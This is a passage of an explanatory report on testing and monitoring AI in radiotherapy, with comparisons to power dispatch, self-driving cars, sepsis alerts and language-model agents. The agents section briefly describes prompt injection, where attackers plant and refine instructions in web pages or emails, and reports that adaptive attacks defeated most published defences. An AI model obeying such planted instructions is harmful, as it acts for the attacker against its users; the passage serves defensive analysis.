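According to King's College London's *AI tool for radiotherapy shows promise in global effort* (2026), the system planned treatment to a high standard in more than 95% of cervical cancer cases and 85% of prostate cases. The head and neck results were due later in 2026. ecancer's *AI tool for radiotherapy can support the global effort* (2026) quotes the chief investigator, Ajay Aggarwal, as saying the system could cut planning from many hours spread over several weeks to just over an hour.

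The cervical result meets the study's target, but the prostate result apparently does not. With about 330 patients, the 95% confidence interval around 85% runs from roughly 81% to 89%, entirely below 90%. The university nevertheless describes 85% as suitable for routine use. That may be reasonable if staff review every plan and correct the other 15%, but the procedure then depends on that review, which ARCHERY did not test.

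Nobody graded the hospitals' own plans by the same rules, so the study does not show whether 85% is better or worse than usual practice. The 95% benchmark came from the literature.

### When the choice affects a real patient

An experiment at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto measured how much a simulated decision can differ from a real one. McIntosh and colleagues published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2021, and Ridley's *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?* summarises the results. For each prostate cancer patient, doctors rated a machine-learning plan and a human planner's plan without being told which was which, and chose the one they would use. The first phase used 50 past cases. In the second, the patients were awaiting treatment and received the chosen plan.

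| | Simulation | Real treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Machine plan acceptable | 92% | 86% |
| Machine plan chosen over the human one | 83% | 61% |

If the two phases were equally large, as the overall figure of 72% implies, the drop from 83% to 61% is about 2.5 standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The investigators attribute it mainly to a change in the doctors' perceptions of the machine's plans and their preferences about them. Since the doctors judged the plans blind, this explanation holds only if they could recognise a machine plan by its style or became warier of any plan that looked unusual. Alternatively, the doctors may have known something about their current patients that the plans did not reflect. But *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Prostate Cancer* notes that the machine plans they turned down more often were better on quantitative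 measures and had passed a consensus review.

Whatever the cause, a clinic that had relied on the simulation would have overestimated how often doctors would use the system. Even so, the machine-learning process took a median of 47 hours, compared with 118 for the usual one, and the centre went on to use it for most of its prostate patients. In the uncertainty-map study in the previous section, the oncologists also behaved unexpectedly, using the maps mainly as a reason to leave contours alone.

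### An error that appeared in the recurrence rate

A treatment plan can pass every check in the clinic and still be inadequate if the checks rely on the same wrong model as the plan. Latifi and colleagues at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida documented such a case in *Study of 201 Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Patients* (2014). All the patients were prescribed 50 Gy in five sessions, and every plan had to give that dose to 95% of the PTV. For 116 patients, the software computed the dose with a pencil-beam algorithm, which is fast but inaccurate in lung because it poorly models the sideways spread of electrons through low-density tissue. For the other 85, it used collapsed cone convolution, which is more accurate.

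The cancer came back in or beside the treated area in 25 of the 116 pencil-beam patients (22%) and 4 of the other 85 (5%). The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of recurrence over time, was 3.4 (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 9.83). The dose reaching 95% of the PTV differed by 9.8 Gy between the two algorithms, so a plan calculated to deliver 50 Gy there delivered roughly 40 Gy.

The comparison was not randomised. The two groups had different planning software and treatment machines, and the pencil-beam patients had longer follow-up (a median of 24 months, compared with 17). The investigators considered other explanations and thought them unlikely. A larger analysis of patients from several hospitals later found the same association after adjusting for tumour size and dose. *Comparing the clinical outcomes in stereotactic body radiotherapy for lung tumors* found no difference in local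 control between a simple and an accurate algorithm, but it had only 47 tumours, so even recurrence rates of 22% and 5% would have meant about five recurrences in one group and one in the other.

Physicists could have found the dose error without waiting for recurrences by recalculating old plans with the better algorithm. The recurrences showed that the error had worsened cancer control. An error in a learned model can also stay hidden, and there may be no better algorithm to check it against. If a network always left out one edge of the CTV and reviewers were used to its contours, the dose figures would look correct, and the first sign might be a cluster of relapses at that edge.

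Tracking patient outcomes is a slow way to find such errors and can miss small effects. If a contouring fault raised recurrence from 5% to 7%, investigators would need about 2,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The reduced-margin studies, such as MIRAGE and the Engels cohort, were far smaller.

A few studies have tested learned models on patient outcomes. *Implementation of machine learning in the clinic* (Hong, Eclov and colleagues, 2022) draws lessons from SHIELD-RT, a randomised study of machine learning used to direct extra evaluations during radiotherapy. The review *Recent trends of artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* lists INRT-AIR, in which an algorithm identified suspicious lymph nodes in the neck and doctors left the apparently healthy ones untreated. After two years, no patient had a recurrence confined to the untreated nodes.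 How reassuring this result is depends on the number of patients studied.

### How many cases a safety claim needs

The earlier rule for checking a plan on fresh scenarios also works for a whole procedure. At 95% confidence, the largest failure rate p still compatible with a perfect record in n cases solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For n = 300 this gives p = 0.99%, so 300 cases without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1%. This upper limit is approximately 3/n. Zero failures in 60 patients are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 5%.

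| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

A hospital that treats 300 prostate patients a year could establish a 1% limit in one year and a 0.1% limit in ten, but a 0.01% limit would take a century, and the software would change many times before then.

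The calculation also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If reviewers catch 60% of bad plans, finding none in 300 cases rules out only failure rates above about 1.7%. The cases must also be independent and similar to future patients. Three hundred scans from one scanner give almost no information about a fault that only another scanner would trigger.

For a moderate failure, such as a slight underdose at the edge of the PTV, a limit of 1% may be enough. It is far too weak for a fault that could paralyse or kill a patient, so a clinic has to search for those faults deliberately.

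### Looking for rare failures

In failure-mode analysis, a team lists each step of the process, the ways it could go wrong and the consequences. In the common scoring system, the team rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and how hard it is to notice, then multiplies the three numbers. It addresses the failures with the highest products first.

Ranking failures by the product of their severity, frequency and detectability scores can mislead. Suppose a network often draws the parotid gland 3 mm too large, which the team scores 3 × 8 × 4 = 96. Another fault, swapping left and right when a patient has been scanned in an unusual position, scores 10 × 2 × 4 = 80. The less harmful fault ranks higher, so teams should review every failure with a high severity score, whatever its product.

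The list of risks also depends on who writes it. In an abstract in ESTRO's *Abstract Book PART I* (2026), Lucas, Gilmore and colleagues describe how two experienced centres in different countries separately analysed the risks of their contouring software. One identified 11 risks attributable to the software and the other 18, but only five appeared on both lists.

That small overlap suggests that both centres missed many risks. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. The same method gives 11 × 18 / 5, or about 40 risks, while the two lists together contain 24. The estimate is rough because it assumes that each centre was equally likely to think of any risk, and some risks may have existed at only one centre. Even so, a clinic would benefit from comparing its list with another hospital's before relying on it.

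Once a team has listed the possible faults, it can create them deliberately. Mody and colleagues mention poor image contrast and deformed or surgically removed organs as causes of bad contours. A clinic can collect scans with each of these features and check, for example, whether the network draws a gland that is no longer there. It can also flip a scan left to right, cut off the top slices or load the wrong contouring model, and see whether the software or the staff notice.

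Planting faults is an efficient way to measure how well staff catch them, because every planted case contains a fault and few normal cases do. If staff catch all of 59 planted faults, the clinic can be 95% confident that they catch at least 95% of faults of that type. In the MD Anderson test of planted margin errors, however, two of five physicists missed every one.

Clinics can then use the measured miss rate to estimate how often accidents happen that are too rare to test for directly. A case study in *RO-ILS Education*, which the American Society for Radiation Oncology (ASTRO) publishes using reports from its incident-reporting system, RO-ILS, describes automatic image alignment that matched the wrong vertebra before a high-dose spine treatment. Suppose this happens in one treatment in 1,000, and staff miss one in ten of the planted examples. About one treatment in 10,000 would then go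 to the wrong vertebra. To confirm by counting accidents that the rate is no higher than that, a clinic would need about 30,000 treatments without one.

The multiplication is valid only if staff check as carefully on an ordinary day as they do in the test. They probably look harder when they know a test is under way and less hard when they have not seen a fault for a year. Unannounced tests are more realistic, but the clinic must make sure no planted fault can reach a patient.

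### Introducing the system in steps

In an abstract for ESTRO's 2026 congress, Gerd Heilemann of the Medical University of Vienna recommended a sequence for commissioning AI tools. A clinic defines what the tool is for and tests it on its own patients, paying particular attention to when it fails. It then runs the tool in shadow mode, where the tool processes every new patient but nobody uses the results. Finally, it introduces the tool in phases and monitors it for drift, a gradual loss of performance.

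Shadow mode reveals faults that old data cannot, such as those caused by a new scanning protocol. It does not test how staff respond to the output, and that response changed in Toronto. A phased introduction does test it, and an additional safeguard can stay in place for the first patients. For instance, a second person could draw the target from scratch in every tenth case and compare it with the approved contour.

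### Monitoring edits

The easiest routine measurement is how much staff change the machine's contours. Another group in the ESTRO abstract book monitored head and neck contours for 33 months. The software flagged a contour as an outlier if its surface Dice score at 2 mm fell below 0.9 for critical organs or 0.8 for others, or if a measure of the distance between the two surfaces reached 2 mm. Fewer than 2% of contours were outliers for most organs, but about 20% were for the thin muscles of the throat wall, mainly because a one-voxel correction is large compared with the muscle.

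The group also computed how the edits changed the dose. The average change was close to zero for every organ. In 95% of cases the change was apparently within about 1 Gy for the parotid glands, and between −2.3 and 2.9 Gy for the brainstem. The throat muscles had many outliers but almost no change in dose, which again fits the weak link between geometry and dose in Leiden.

An alarm's threshold should be high enough that normal variation seldom triggers it. Suppose a clinic contours one organ in 100 patients a month, and 2% of those contours are normally outliers. An alarm set at seven or more outliers a month would go off by chance in only 0.4% of months. If a fault tripled the outlier rate to 6%, the alarm would go off in 39% of months, so the clinic would take about two and a half months on average to detect the fault. If it monitored 20 organs this way, it could expect about one false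 alarm a year. A lower threshold would detect the fault sooner but cause more false alarms.

Reviewers anchor on the network's contours, so a falling edit rate can mean less careful review instead of a better network. Comparing the network's contours with ones drawn from scratch in a sample of cases can show which has happened.

A clinic also has to decide how to respond to the edits it sees. One group, also in an ESTRO abstract, sorted its network's results for different organs into four categories: the network was right and the clinic's own habits needed to change, the network had a consistent bias, it made random errors, or it needed only minor edits. Ten regular users then each rated ten contours to test whether they would agree. The categories call for different responses because a consistent bias belongs in M in the error budget, while random errors between patients belong in Σ.

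### Incident reports

Incident reporting systems record only the errors that somebody noticed. British clinics filed 4,829 radiotherapy event reports between August and November 2025, according to *Triannual RTE analysis and learning report issue 48* (2026). Of the reported events, 97.3% had little or no effect on the patient, 1,158 were "good catches", and 89 were serious enough that the clinic had to notify a regulator. By July 2025, more than 780 US facilities, about 31% of the total, had joined the RO-ILS reporting system and had reported more than 45,900 events, according to ASTRO.

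These figures are a poor guide to how often automatic contouring causes harm. *Safer radiotherapy biennual report 9* records that the share of British events involving equipment or IT failures rose from 10.3% in 2021 to 17.0% in 2025. But that category is much broader than contouring software, and the report links the growth in reportable incidents particularly to repeated imaging after equipment faults.

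Reporting habits probably also hide some software errors. An analysis in the same ESTRO abstract book, covering British events in short, high-dose treatments, found that clinics cited organisational causes for only 9% of events and often blamed individuals. If an oncologist approves a wrong automatic contour, the clinic may record the oncologist's slip but not the software's error. Report forms with fields for whether software drew the contour, and which version, would reduce much of this under-reporting.

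Reporting also varies between countries. European Union rules require clinics to have an incident learning system, but *Strengthening incident learning in radiotherapy practice* (Prieto, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) found large differences in how clinics implement this. No reporting system would have caught the Florida dose error, because nobody saw anything go wrong.

### Retesting after a change

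A test result applies only to the version tested, just as a certificate for an optimiser's decisions no longer holds when the solver changes. A software update is the easier change to handle. The clinic keeps a fixed set of past scans, including difficult ones, and runs the new version on all of them. Because the patients are the same, even small differences between versions are easy to see. The clinic can also repeat the Leiden dose test, which takes 45 minutes of computing for a photon plan and two and a half hours for a proton plan. Making one new plan for each of the 100 patients would take about five days of computer time and very little staff time.

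A fixed set of scans cannot test the effect of a new scanner, because the old scans lack its noise and contrast. The clinic has to collect new scans, have staff draw some contours from scratch, and compare the edit rates before and after the change. The same applies if doctors start to treat a different group of patients or adopt a new contouring guideline. A new guideline may make the network's contours wrong even if the network has not changed.

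### What regulators and professional bodies ask for

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) allows the health service to use nine contouring products while developers and hospitals gather more evidence. NICE's *Artificial intelligence technologies to aid contouring for radiotherapy treatment planning* requires a healthcare professional to review the contours. In a 2025 briefing, the Royal College of Radiologists urged the government to fund national uptake. The review requirement is sensible, but it relies on the kind of review that left 70% of the original error in place in the bladder study, so a clinic should measure how well its own review works.

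The American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM, 2025) published general guidance on how physicists should independently validate "black box" vendor software instead of relying on the manufacturer's data. It has also set minimum tests for dose-calculation algorithms, before clinical use and as routine checks. Guidance specific to AI is less settled. In spring 2026, a task force at the American Society for Radiation Oncology (ASTRO) was still developing recommendations on commissioning, quality assurance and ongoing monitoring, according to ASTROnews' *Spring Issue, Vol 29, No. 2* (2026).

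Regulators also inspect how staff carry out the process. After its 2024 inspections, the French nuclear safety authority (ASNR) reported that errors in outlining targets and organs still reveal organisational weaknesses. ASNR's *La radioprotection dans les installations de radiothérapie externe* concludes that clinics need to evaluate their safety barriers regularly.

Individual hospitals still have to do most of the testing. Mody (2026), in *Automated quality assurance of deep learning contours in head-and-neck radiotherapy*, points out that there is little discussion of benchmark data for particular countries or populations, so each clinic has to assemble its own test set from records that are often untidy. Shared test sets would save effort and support stronger claims. If thirty hospitals each checked 100 cases and found no failures, they could together rule out an average failure rate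 above 0.1%, although the rate at any one hospital might still be higher.

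## Using these methods outside radiotherapy

Margins, robust plans and fallback rules work in radiotherapy partly because of the kind of problem it is. Five conditions matter most:

- Errors have useful units. A clinic measures a position error in millimetres and adds a margin in millimetres.
- Similar decisions repeat, so past errors are a guide to future ones.
- Staff can often check the true value later, for example by scanning the patient on the treatment table.
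- Nobody is trying to cause the error.
- A cautious action exists. Staff can hold the beam or return to the stored plan.

Radiotherapy itself doesn't meet all five conditions everywhere. Clinics can't check an individual patient's complication risk, so complication models need trials instead of margins. An optimiser that finds a model's weak spots also has much the same effect as an opponent, although nobody intends it.

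The table compares four other settings with these conditions.

| Condition | Power dispatch | Driving | Hospital alerts | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful units | Megawatts | Metres for positions, none for a misread scene | A risk score whose meaning varies by hospital | Mostly none |
| Similar decisions repeat | Every 5 to 15 minutes | Constantly in ordinary traffic, rarely at road closures | Every 15 minutes for each patient | For routine tasks only |
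| True value known later | Within minutes | Within seconds | Partly, because definitions differ and treatment changes the outcome | Sometimes |
| Nobody causes the error | Usually | Usually | Usually | No |
| Cautious action | Reserve capacity, at a cost | Slowing or staying off a road, though stopping can be dangerous | An extra check on the patient, which takes staff time | Asking a person, or doing nothing |

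### Power dispatch

Grid operators have to match generation to demand at every moment, and wind forecasts are never exact. Yi, Maldonado and Subramanyam (2025), in *Chance-Constrained DC Optimal Power Flow Using Constraint-Informed Statistical Estimation*, describe a standard way to schedule generators under this uncertainty. Each controllable generator has a planned output p̄ and a share α of the total wind forecast error Ω. Its actual output is

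p = p̄ − αΩ

If the wind farms together produce 100 MW less than forecast, a generator with a 0.4 share of the shortfall produces 40 MW more than planned. The shares add up to 1, so the generators make up the whole shortfall. The optimiser finds the cheapest schedule that keeps each generator and transmission line within its limits with a stated probability, so every limit is a chance constraint.

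If Ω follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and standard deviation σ, the upper limit on a generator becomes

p̄ ≤ p_max − zασ

The last term is a safety margin. For a 500 MW generator with a share of 0.4, a σ of 100 MW and an allowed failure rate of 5%, z is 1.64 and the margin is 66 MW. The operator can therefore plan for at most 434 MW.

The error budget, the margin and the chance constraint all carry over unchanged, and the operator learns the true wind output within minutes, but the assumed distribution has to be replaced. Statistical studies cited by Yi and colleagues found that distributions with heavier tails can describe wind forecast errors better than the normal distribution does. In an invented example, the error has a standard deviation of 60 MW in 90% of periods and 260 MW in the other 10%, when the weather is changing quickly, which gives an overall standard deviation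 of 100 MW. A margin set to fail in 5% of periods under a normal distribution with the same standard deviation then fails in only 2.9%, so it is too cautious. A margin set to fail in 0.1% of periods fails in 1.2%, about twelve times as often as intended.

Yi and colleagues instead describe the errors as a mixture of several normal distributions. They fit the mixture only to the quantities that enter the constraints, which are the total error for the generators and two numbers for each line. This takes far less data than fitting the errors of every wind farm jointly. Together, these two choices made schedules considerably more reliable on data not used for fitting, especially when the errors had a single peak and heavy tails.

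Each limit applies to a single line or generator, as with separate dose goals, so a grid with 100 lines can meet every limit and still quite often have an overload somewhere.

Belgium's grid operator sizes part of its reserve capacity each day according to the expected risks (Elia, 2022). De Vos, Stevens and colleagues had earlier tested this idea with machine learning in *Dynamic dimensioning approach for operating reserves*. According to the vendor, in N-SIDE's *Dimensioning of balancing capacity*, the software now in use combines machine learning with simulation to predict the risk for each hour of the next day, using inputs that include wind, solar and demand forecasts. Holding more reserve when the predicted risk is higher is like giving patients with unusual anatomy a wider margin.

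Grid operators also have fallbacks. Elia (2026), Belgium's grid operator, expected that on some spring and summer weekends, with strong sun and low demand, the market would not offer enough ways to reduce generation or raise consumption, and that it would have to rely on last-resort measures such as emergency support from neighbouring operators. An operator that expects to use its fallback regularly needs to know how often the fallback fails. Neighbouring countries often have sunny weekends at the same time, so their help may be scarce when Belgium needs it.

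### Driving and robotics

A self-driving car has to predict where people and vehicles will be over the next few seconds. A planner can surround each prediction with a conformal set, which has a stated chance of containing the true position, and choose a path that avoids every position in the set. Bao and colleagues show that this approach is stricter than necessary, because the path may be safe even when the true position lies outside the set.

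Suppose a pedestrian is walking beside a lane, and the error in their predicted distance from it is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. A 90% range extends 0.82 m in each direction, so a car using that range has to allow for the pedestrian being 0.82 m closer than predicted. But the error is dangerous only if the pedestrian is closer than predicted, so an allowance of 0.64 m covers 90% of cases.

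Bao and colleagues propose a method that generalises this. For each past case, it finds the smallest amount of extra caution that would have made every permitted decision safe, then uses a conformal limit on these amounts for the next case. They prove that their method permits every decision that the stricter method would, with the same guarantee.

The 90% in the example is far too low for driving. A one-in-a-million failure rate requires at least 999,999 independent past cases, which a large fleet may be able to collect in ordinary traffic. It is harder to ensure that new cases resemble the old ones. A pedestrian who sees the car may stop or speed up, so a different driving style can change the movements the model has to predict.

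Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, faced a different kind of error in November 2026. On 5 November, three of its driverless cars entered a freeway construction zone in California, and the next day one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an imminent hazard. The same day, Waymo paused freeway rides for customers in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). It kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Waymo said the construction zone encounters had caused no collisions or injuries.

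Waymo had already tried to fix this problem. Similar incidents had occurred on 18 May, and CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars driving past ramp closure signs. Waymo updated its software over about six weeks and prepared to return to Bay Area freeways at the end of July (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). About three months later, its cars were in a construction zone again. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) dates two further recalls to 20 November. They concerned closed freeway lanes and police hand signals, and covered all 4,488 driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

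A wider gap around each predicted position does not help if the software misreads which lanes are open, because a car can keep a safe distance from every cone and still be in a closed lane. The quiet months after the July update were also weak evidence that it had fixed the problem. If the fleet had met 300 closures without a mistake, for example, an error rate of 1% per closure would still have been plausible.

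Error measurement and conformal sets therefore transfer to predicted positions, but they need new data whenever the driving style changes. For misread scenes, developers can instead stage many closures on a test track, with police officers directing traffic by hand, and count the failures. Nothing corresponds to a margin for these errors. The fallback transfers, but it has to cover the whole fleet, because every car with the same software may have the same fault. In radiotherapy, the equivalent would be to stop using a contouring network for all patients after it drew one organ wrongly. The pause was a cautious action that caused little disruption, because the cars could still use city streets. The choice is harder for a car already on a freeway, since stopping in a live lane may be more dangerous than driving on.

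### Hospital alerts

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. The medical records company Epic sells a model that scores every patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and a hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert to staff.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), researchers at the University of Michigan tested the first version of the model on 38,455 hospital stays. Its AUC was 0.63, much lower than the developer had reported. At the alert threshold studied, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). It still raised alerts for 18% of all patients, and only about one in eight of those had sepsis.

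The researchers and Epic disagreed partly about what counts as sepsis. One of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The equivalent in contouring would be two hospitals disagreeing about which tissue belongs to the prostate.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. It did better than the first version at every site. The table gives the threshold that each system would need to catch 60% of the sepsis cases:

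| Health system | AUC | Threshold score | Alerted patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory, Georgia | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan copied Emory's threshold, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. Even without that change, its real coverage is lower than the table suggests, because the model gives no reliable score during a patient's first hour without a blood count, and 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases occurred in that period. If those cases are counted as missed, the threshold of 14 catches about 42% of all cases. More than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

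A model's measured accuracy also depends on how investigators count alerts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. When they used only the highest score from each stay, the AUC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for each true one. When they judged every hourly prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for each true one. Nurses and doctors deal with alerts one at a time, so the second result is closer to their experience. Muting alerts for some hours after the first one, as hospitals often do, lowered the AUC to 0.53, barely better than chance, probably because early false alerts silenced later true ones.

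An alert protects a patient only if somebody acts on it. Suppose a threshold catches 60% of sepsis cases and staff act on 80% of the alerts, so 48% of patients with sepsis benefit. A lower threshold catches 80% of cases but produces more false alarms. If staff tire of these and act on only half of the alerts, only 40% of patients with sepsis benefit.

Trials also suggest that the response to a prediction matters at least as much as the model. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of nursing research, includes a randomised study in which a visible septic-shock alert made no difference to the rate of early treatment (39.0% and 38.9% in the two groups). In another study in the review, an alert prompted a short meeting between nurse and physician, after which the rate of care escalation was 10.4 percentage points lower among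 patients near the threshold. In *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024) randomised the order in which 45 Saudi wards switched on an alert based on a simple clinical score. Among 60,055 patients, deaths in hospital within 90 days were 15% lower with the alert, and staff gave fluids and ordered blood tests more often.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine studies of AI tools in live use and reached a similar conclusion about how hospitals route alerts and act on them. Four found fewer deaths, but three of those were not randomised.

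Local validation, silent running before release and monitoring all carry over from radiotherapy to sepsis alerts. In place of the margin, each hospital needs to choose an alert threshold, plan a response and limit the number of alerts. Predictions can only partly be checked against the true value later, because the alert changes the outcome. It may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used. They acknowledge that this could make the model look more accurate than it is. A trial is needed to show whether the alerts save lives.

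### Language-model agents

A language-model agent reads text, chooses an action such as running a command or sending an email, reads the result and chooses again. Its errors have no natural measure of distance like the millimetres used in radiotherapy. A command that deletes the wrong folder may differ from the right one by a single character, while a long, clumsy command may do no harm. A team can instead group errors by the harm they do, such as those that waste time, those that can be undone and those that can't, and count the errors in each group.

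Small error rates matter in long tasks. An agent that takes each step correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, completes 100 steps without a mistake in 37% of tasks. To reach 95%, it needs a failure rate of about 0.05% per step, and confirming that rate would take nearly 6,000 test steps without a failure. In a course of radiotherapy, random errors partly cancel over the sessions. An agent's mistakes often compound instead, because one wrong belief about a file early in the task can cause errors in every later step. But agents can also notice and repair their mistakes, so multiplying per-step success rates can be too pessimistic. Measuring success on whole tasks accounts for both effects.

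Conformal methods can filter an agent's statements. In the framework of Bao and colleagues, the unknown quantity can be which of a model's claims are valid, and the safe set then keeps only claims that are all valid with a stated probability. This guarantee can remove much of an answer. If an answer contains ten claims, each independently 95% likely to be true, all ten are true only 60% of the time, and a 90% guarantee allows only two of them. An empty answer always meets the guarantee, so a team has to report how much useful content remains. Removing a step from a plan is harder than removing a claim from an answer, because later steps may depend on it.

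Another approach is to let the model decline to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argued that common tests encourage guessing because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. It proposed stating a confidence threshold t and giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 90%. OpenAI's summary of the paper compared two of its models on short factual questions. The older model declined 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while the newer one declined 52% and got 26% wrong. Declining prevented many errors, but the newer model was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered, so users could not assume an answer was reliable just because the model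 had given one.

Deliberate attacks break the statistical guarantees. An attacker can plant instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read, and keep changing them until they work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against such planted instructions and against prompts that bypass a model's safety training. The original papers had reported almost no successful attacks against most of these defences, but when the attacks were adapted to each defence, more than 90% succeeded against most of them. The original tests had measured the failure rate on a fixed set of attacks, which did not bound the rate on attacks chosen to beat the defence. Thind and colleagues found the same gap when an optimiser chose the inputs.

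Fallbacks, planted faults and counts of failures over whole tasks can be used unchanged for AI agents. Limits on what the agent may do can replace the margin, such as having it work on a copy of the data or requiring a person's approval before it sends money. Like hospital alerts, approval requests may go unread after a person has approved hundreds of harmless ones. No equivalent of the error budget works against an attacker, because past errors don't predict the next attack. Withholding a permission from the agent works whatever the attacker writes, provided that software outside the model enforces the restriction.

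### Worst cases and averages

Many engineers consider worst-case methods too cautious to be useful. For example, a car that allowed for every physically possible movement of a pedestrian could hardly drive down a shopping street. *Explanatory document RCC sizing 2026* describes a similar problem in sizing the reserves that Nordic grid operators share. Covering 100% of past cases let outliers inflate the estimated need, while covering 99% or less consistently threatened the limits for secure operation, so the operators chose 99.5%.

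The opposing view is that good average performance doesn't justify a decision that nobody can undo. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). That is a strong argument for letting the cars operate, but it gives little information about how safe they are in closed freeway lanes, which make up a tiny share of those miles and could have construction workers on foot.

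The two views partly answer different questions. An average is the right basis for comparing a whole system with its alternative, such as human drivers. A single precaution within the system is worthwhile if the expected harm it prevents exceeds the burden it imposes. If that burden is 1 unit per use and a failure causes 10,000 units of harm, the precaution is worthwhile when the chance of failure is above 1 in 10,000. Ruling out a failure rate that high takes about 30,000 independent cases without a failure. A team with 500 cases cannot tell whether the precaution is needed, so it should take the precaution if the harm is irreversible and the burden is small.

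Worst-case planning is therefore most useful for rare, irreversible harms whose probability nobody can measure. For frequent, correctable errors, a measured failure rate is a better guide, and planning for the worst case mostly adds drawbacks. In both cases, data should determine as far as possible which errors the plan covers, as in the Nordic choice of 99.5%.

### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer can put these questions to the team behind any system that turns predictions into actions:

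1. What does the model predict, and which action depends on it?
2. In what units does the team measure errors, and how does harm grow with their size? If there are no such units, which kinds of error are unacceptable?
3. How many independent cases produced the error estimates? Do the estimates separate errors common to all cases, errors that persist within one case and errors that vary from moment to moment?
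4. Which people or situations do those cases leave out?
5. How often may the procedure fail, how bad may a failure be, and who decided?
6. Does an optimiser, a user or an attacker choose the inputs? If so, did the team test the system on inputs chosen in that way?
7. Does acting on the prediction change the outcome? If so, what evidence shows that acting helps?
8. Which check, independent of the model, would find an error that the model makes with high confidence?
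9. What is the fallback, what triggers it, how often does the team expect to use it, and how often does it fail?
10. What share of planted errors do the human reviewers catch at their normal workload?
11. How many cases without a failure support the safety claim, and is that enough for the worst plausible harm?
12. Which changes to the software, the users or the surroundings require a new test, and who can stop every copy of the system at once?
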